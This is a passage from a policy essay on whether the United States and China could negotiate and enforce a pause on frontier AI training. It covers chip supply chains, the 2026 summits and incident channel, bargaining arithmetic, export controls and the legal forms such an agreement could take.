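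Few companies can make AI chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium, and a data center with 100,000 of those chips is difficult to hide. These are AI's closest similarities to the technologies that treaties have successfully restricted. The similarities weaken as the limit on training compute falls. A site with a thousand H100s, enough to break MIRI's limit, is harder to detect, more like the faint tremors of June 2020 than a 150-kiloton explosion. A limit near 10^26 FLOP would be much easier to check, but it would allow training runs up to the size of the largest in 2025.

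## Would an agreement between two countries be enough, and would they sign it?

The United States and China could start a pause on frontier AI the way the United States and the Soviet Union started the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those rivals submitted matching drafts in 1967, and most other countries joined over the next few decades. A US–China pause probably couldn't last more than a few years without other countries, but the two governments together have leverage over nearly everyone who makes or buys AI chips. Neither seems to want a pause now. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed to talk about AI accidents, but neither had offered to stop any training.

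### What lies outside the two countries

The most important factories are outside the US and China. TSMC is based in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and the memory makers SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The governments there would have to enforce any rules on chip production.

Developers in other countries could also continue. Mistral, a French company in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025, trains general-purpose models. The Gulf states have money and electricity, and one campus in Abu Dhabi is planned to reach five gigawatts. That could run about five million H100-equivalents at the rate OpenAI's data centers used in 2025, roughly a kilowatt each. The five leading American companies together had 6.1 million at the end of that year.

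The two governments also could not take back models that companies have already published. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that almost all of China's models are open source. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one and train it further.

Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a pact would last only a couple of years before the next developer undid it. The figures on algorithmic progress make this plausible. If the computing needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, matching one trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. A cluster of 20,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that in 81 days. The chips would cost about $625 million at 2025 prices, which several governments and companies could afford.

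That developer would only have reached the point where the others stopped. Further progress would be slower because there would be no better model to copy. But neither the US nor China would be likely to let a third country overtake it, so the treaty might collapse soon after one caught up.

The two governments could do a good deal to prevent this:

| Outside the two countries | What it offers a developer who won't stop | What Washington and Beijing could do |
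|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | New processors | Hold back orders and American equipment |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Machines for a new fab | Restrict American-made parts, such as the EUV light source |
| SK hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | High-bandwidth memory | Put pressure on their factories in China and their sales to Nvidia |
| Mistral (France) | Experienced staff | Limit its supply of new chips, and negotiate with France |
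| Gulf data centers | Electricity, and chips already installed | Refuse export licenses for more chips |
| Published open-weight models | A model to start from | Prevent new releases, though nobody can recall the old ones |

Both countries have used such pressure before. American lobbying helped persuade the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China. In 2025, China responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A developer who needed both new chips and Chinese minerals would find it hard to defy both governments.

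Pressure would be less effective against chips that other countries already own. MIRI's draft would let members sabotage or destroy AI hardware to stop dangerous development, but few would believe a threat to do this to France, which has nuclear weapons. The US and China would have to persuade most governments to join, and they would need to offer them something in return.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power to countries that joined. A pause could offer monitored chips and the right to train narrow models, so the exemptions would matter for diplomacy as well as for science. A Korean materials laboratory would have little reason to lobby against the treaty if it could work much as before, but a German drug company would have good reason to if it needed American and Chinese approval for every mid-sized training run. Other countries would find it easier to join if they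 had a share in those decisions, as they do in the sister version of MIRI's draft.

Chinese experts disagree somewhat about how to begin. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign-policy institute, arguing that only China and the United States have the resources and convening power to lead other countries to an effective framework. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of technological powers and wants the Global South included. A treaty could satisfy both views by starting with the two countries and promising others membership on a fixed date.

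The two governments are forming separate international groups. China has launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States has Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains. A country in one group might be reluctant to accept inspectors from the other.

Taiwan would be the most delicate case. Inspectors would have to work inside TSMC's factories, but China claims the island and would object to Taiwan joining the treaty as a state, and Taiwan would not welcome Chinese inspectors. Nuclear inspections offer a possible model. The International Atomic Energy Agency has checked Taiwan's nuclear material for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement for chips would require Chinese officials to trust neutral inspectors at the world's most important chip factories.

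### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held only one formal AI dialogue before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and the talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Later in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared in June 2026.

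Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. After the summit, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose more narrowly, as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Washington had not published a matching statement by June, according to Asia Society.

At the next summit, in Washington in late September, the governments went a little further, agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

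The incident channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to handle the messages. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country is a likely trigger, since officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack. A pause would need the same kind of domestic reporting, so the channel would be useful preparation even though it restricts nothing.

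On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule also covers overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times.

Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In a speech at the same gathering, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the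 technology almost completely good but said it had some bad elements to watch.

Some reports credited the meeting with a larger result. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) traces the phrase in its title to an NBC interview with Trump. He said he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The Chinese readout includes Xi's call for human control and a general pledge to cooperate on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting. The reported agreement on guardrails therefore rests on Trump's description of the conversation.

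On November 20, Bessent gave a more specific account, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major operations by itself. VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that eight days later neither government had explained how it would work.

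It is unclear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Reports from Shenzhen describe Trump and Xi discussing AI but mention no separate session between officials. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

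In these understandings, neither country's commitment depends on the other's, as it would in a pause. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that in 2024, each country thought it was sensible to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons whatever the other did, and they announced their promises together. They recommend the same approach for AI, and think the talks should not aim at a binding treaty. To pause frontier AI, each government would have to give up something it wants, and would do so only if the other did too. Nothing the two governments announced in 2026 is conditional in that way.

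### What each side would gain or lose

Trump thinks the United States is at least a year ahead, perhaps a year and a half. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent also calls American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

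A pause could preserve that lead for a while. Under MIRI's limits, American companies could keep running their existing models, and Chinese companies couldn't legally train anything to match them until methods had improved enough, perhaps two to six years later. The lead would gradually shrink as methods improved, unless the treaty also held back research or lowered the limit.

China would see the same terms as several years in second place. Japan accepted a similar position in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

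For China, staying in second place under a pause might still be better than losing a race. A pause would also restrain the American companies that Beijing has most reason to worry about. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and the Center for American Progress suggests that the party probably fears a runaway American model more than a Chinese one. The party believes it has its own laboratories under control. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side had raised doubts about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough.

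China has also indicated what it would want from any talks on rules. In a post before the September meeting, the state broadcaster CCTV asked for a distinction between real security threats and technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already mostly met the second demand, since its government reviews American frontier models before release and exempts Chinese open-weight ones. But the American criteria are secret, so Beijing can't easily confirm that.

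Each government suspects that the other would use a slowdown to get ahead. Trump said of the Chinese, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading", and Global Times described Amodei's plan as a way to hold China back. In September, Bessent said that the United States can't pause because China won't. This is slightly more hopeful because it implies that a Chinese offer might matter, though it's unclear whether he meant that.

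Some simple arithmetic shows why confidence on both sides is such an obstacle. Suppose that the winner of a race gets all the benefits of advanced AI, that a pause lets the two countries share them, and that racing carries a risk *r* of ruining both. A government that puts its chance of winning at *q* should accept a pause if its share is more than:

(1 − *r*) × *q*

If both governments think the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%, the shares they demand add up to 1 − *r*, where *r* is the risk. That is less than the whole, so some division would suit both. If China instead puts its own chance at 50% while the United States still puts its own at 80%, the demands add up to 1.3 × (1 − *r*), and a division can satisfy both only if the risk is at least 23%.

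These numbers are invented, like Gan's payoffs, and a real race might not have a single winner. But the second case resembles the present. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks September's modest results may be about the most the relationship allows. By this arithmetic, evidence that frontier AI is dangerous would improve the chances of a deal more than summits do, provided both governments believed it.

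### Do chip controls help or prevent a deal?

Supporters of export controls say the controls give the United States bargaining power. They argue that China will agree to a pause only if it expects to lose a race, so Washington would be foolish to let it catch up in computing first. The example above gives this argument some support. If controls lowered China's estimate of its chances of winning from 50% to 30%, a deal would become possible at a risk of about 9% instead of 23%.

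Critics reply that a deal needs trust as well as pressure, and that the two countries lack it. China would have to believe that the United States would keep its side. If China saw a one-in-three chance that the United States would cheat and leave it with nothing, it would want a larger share to compensate. The necessary risk would then rise from 9% to 20%, which would erase most of the gain from the controls.

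Chinese scholars mostly stress the damage. Cai observes that the harder each country seeks security through a technological advantage, the less secure both may become. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that the United States needs to take concrete steps to deal with the new source of friction. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the Shenzhen summit would not change Washington's choice to compete, and warned against "excessive illusions". State media and official pressure limit what Chinese experts can say in public, so their agreement on this point is weaker evidence than it looks.

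Some think the two countries can cooperate on safety while they compete. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues this in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would start with narrow work, such as comparing ways to test models and agreeing on terms. McGuire, who wants tighter controls, also thinks such controls would not prevent cooperation on safety.

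The events of November support them as far as talks go. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome two days after the new chip rule and still asked for cooperation on AI. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told The Straits Times that Beijing needed Trump's goodwill to stop further controls, which suggests that the controls give Washington some influence. But agreeing to talk requires very little of China, far less than accepting inspectors and a cap on training would.

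Washington can use the controls to bargain for a pause only if it is willing to relax them in return. Otherwise, they may slow China down but can't secure its consent. McGuire wants export controls kept out of the safety talks, and so do MacCarthy and Schonander, who, writing for Brookings, expressly reject trading chips for Chinese restraint. Democrats in the new Congress are likely to push for stricter controls on high-end chips, according to William Yang of the International Crisis Group.

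The influence may also fade. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they may buy under license, because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are many years behind. Each Chinese fab that replaces American supplies makes the controls less valuable and would be another factory for inspectors to watch. If Washington wants to relax the controls in return for an agreement, it would be better to do so early, perhaps by offering China chips with built-in verification as part of an inspected pause. The chips would give China a reason to sign and help to enforce the agreement.

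### A treaty or an executive agreement?

Under US law, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. Neither party has that many seats, so supporters would need votes from both. That threshold is hard for arms control treaties to meet. In 1999, the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48.

A president can avoid the Senate's two-thirds vote with an executive agreement, which still binds the United States under international law. He can make one on his own authority or seek approval from an ordinary majority in both houses, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 for an interim agreement that limited American and Soviet missiles. He can also make a political commitment, which has no legal force. Barack Obama did this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Donald Trump withdrew from it three years later.

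Senate approval would make an agreement harder to reach without making it much harder to leave. In 2019 Trump withdrew the US from a treaty on medium-range missiles that the Senate had approved in 1988. China would have to consider this before it gave anything up. Trump has two years left in office, so a five-year pause like the one Finke proposes would depend on his successor, whatever legal form the pause took.

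The form of the agreement matters more inside the United States. A president's signature alone would not let officials forbid a company to train a model. In June 2026 the government used export control law to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew one of them from the public. But a rule about foreign access is a weak basis for banning a training run in the United States, and a weaker one for admitting Chinese inspectors. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a law, as it did in 1998 to open American chemical plants to inspection. Even a treaty approved by 67 senators would probably need such a law.

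Such a law would also make the pause harder to abandon, because a later president couldn't repeal it alone. An executive agreement that both houses approved, with a law to enforce it, therefore looks more realistic than a Senate treaty and nearly as durable. Congress doesn't yet have the votes to pass these measures. After the November elections, in which the Republicans lost ground, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But the president opposes controls and could veto a bill.

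China has fewer formal obstacles. The standing committee of its legislature ratifies treaties, but the party's leaders make the decision. Foreign governments would worry more about whether local officials and companies obeyed the treaty, a Chinese compliance concern they also had when factories there kept making a banned ozone-destroying gas.

Neither government has an office that could run a pause. Asia Society describes the problem as a gap between expertise and authority. The American center that tests frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't license or block them and relies on voluntary arrangements with companies. In April the White House pushed out the center's new director after four days. The security agencies have more power but less experience testing models. China spreads the work across even more government bodies and has no evaluator with clear authority.

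Asia Society expects the two governments to build a set of limited measures, beginning with measures on cyberattacks and biological weapons, rather than sign a single arms control treaty. It expects this to take at least one or two years. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls such a treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

These forecasts may be too cautious, since American policy has already changed quickly once. An administration that disliked regulation began reviewing frontier models within months of learning what Anthropic's Mythos could do to software. Another serious incident could change minds in Washington and Beijing just as fast. Governments would still need time to train inspectors and build a registry of chips, and Scher and Thiergart think even the registry would take most of a year. Any that may want a pause later would have to start this work now.
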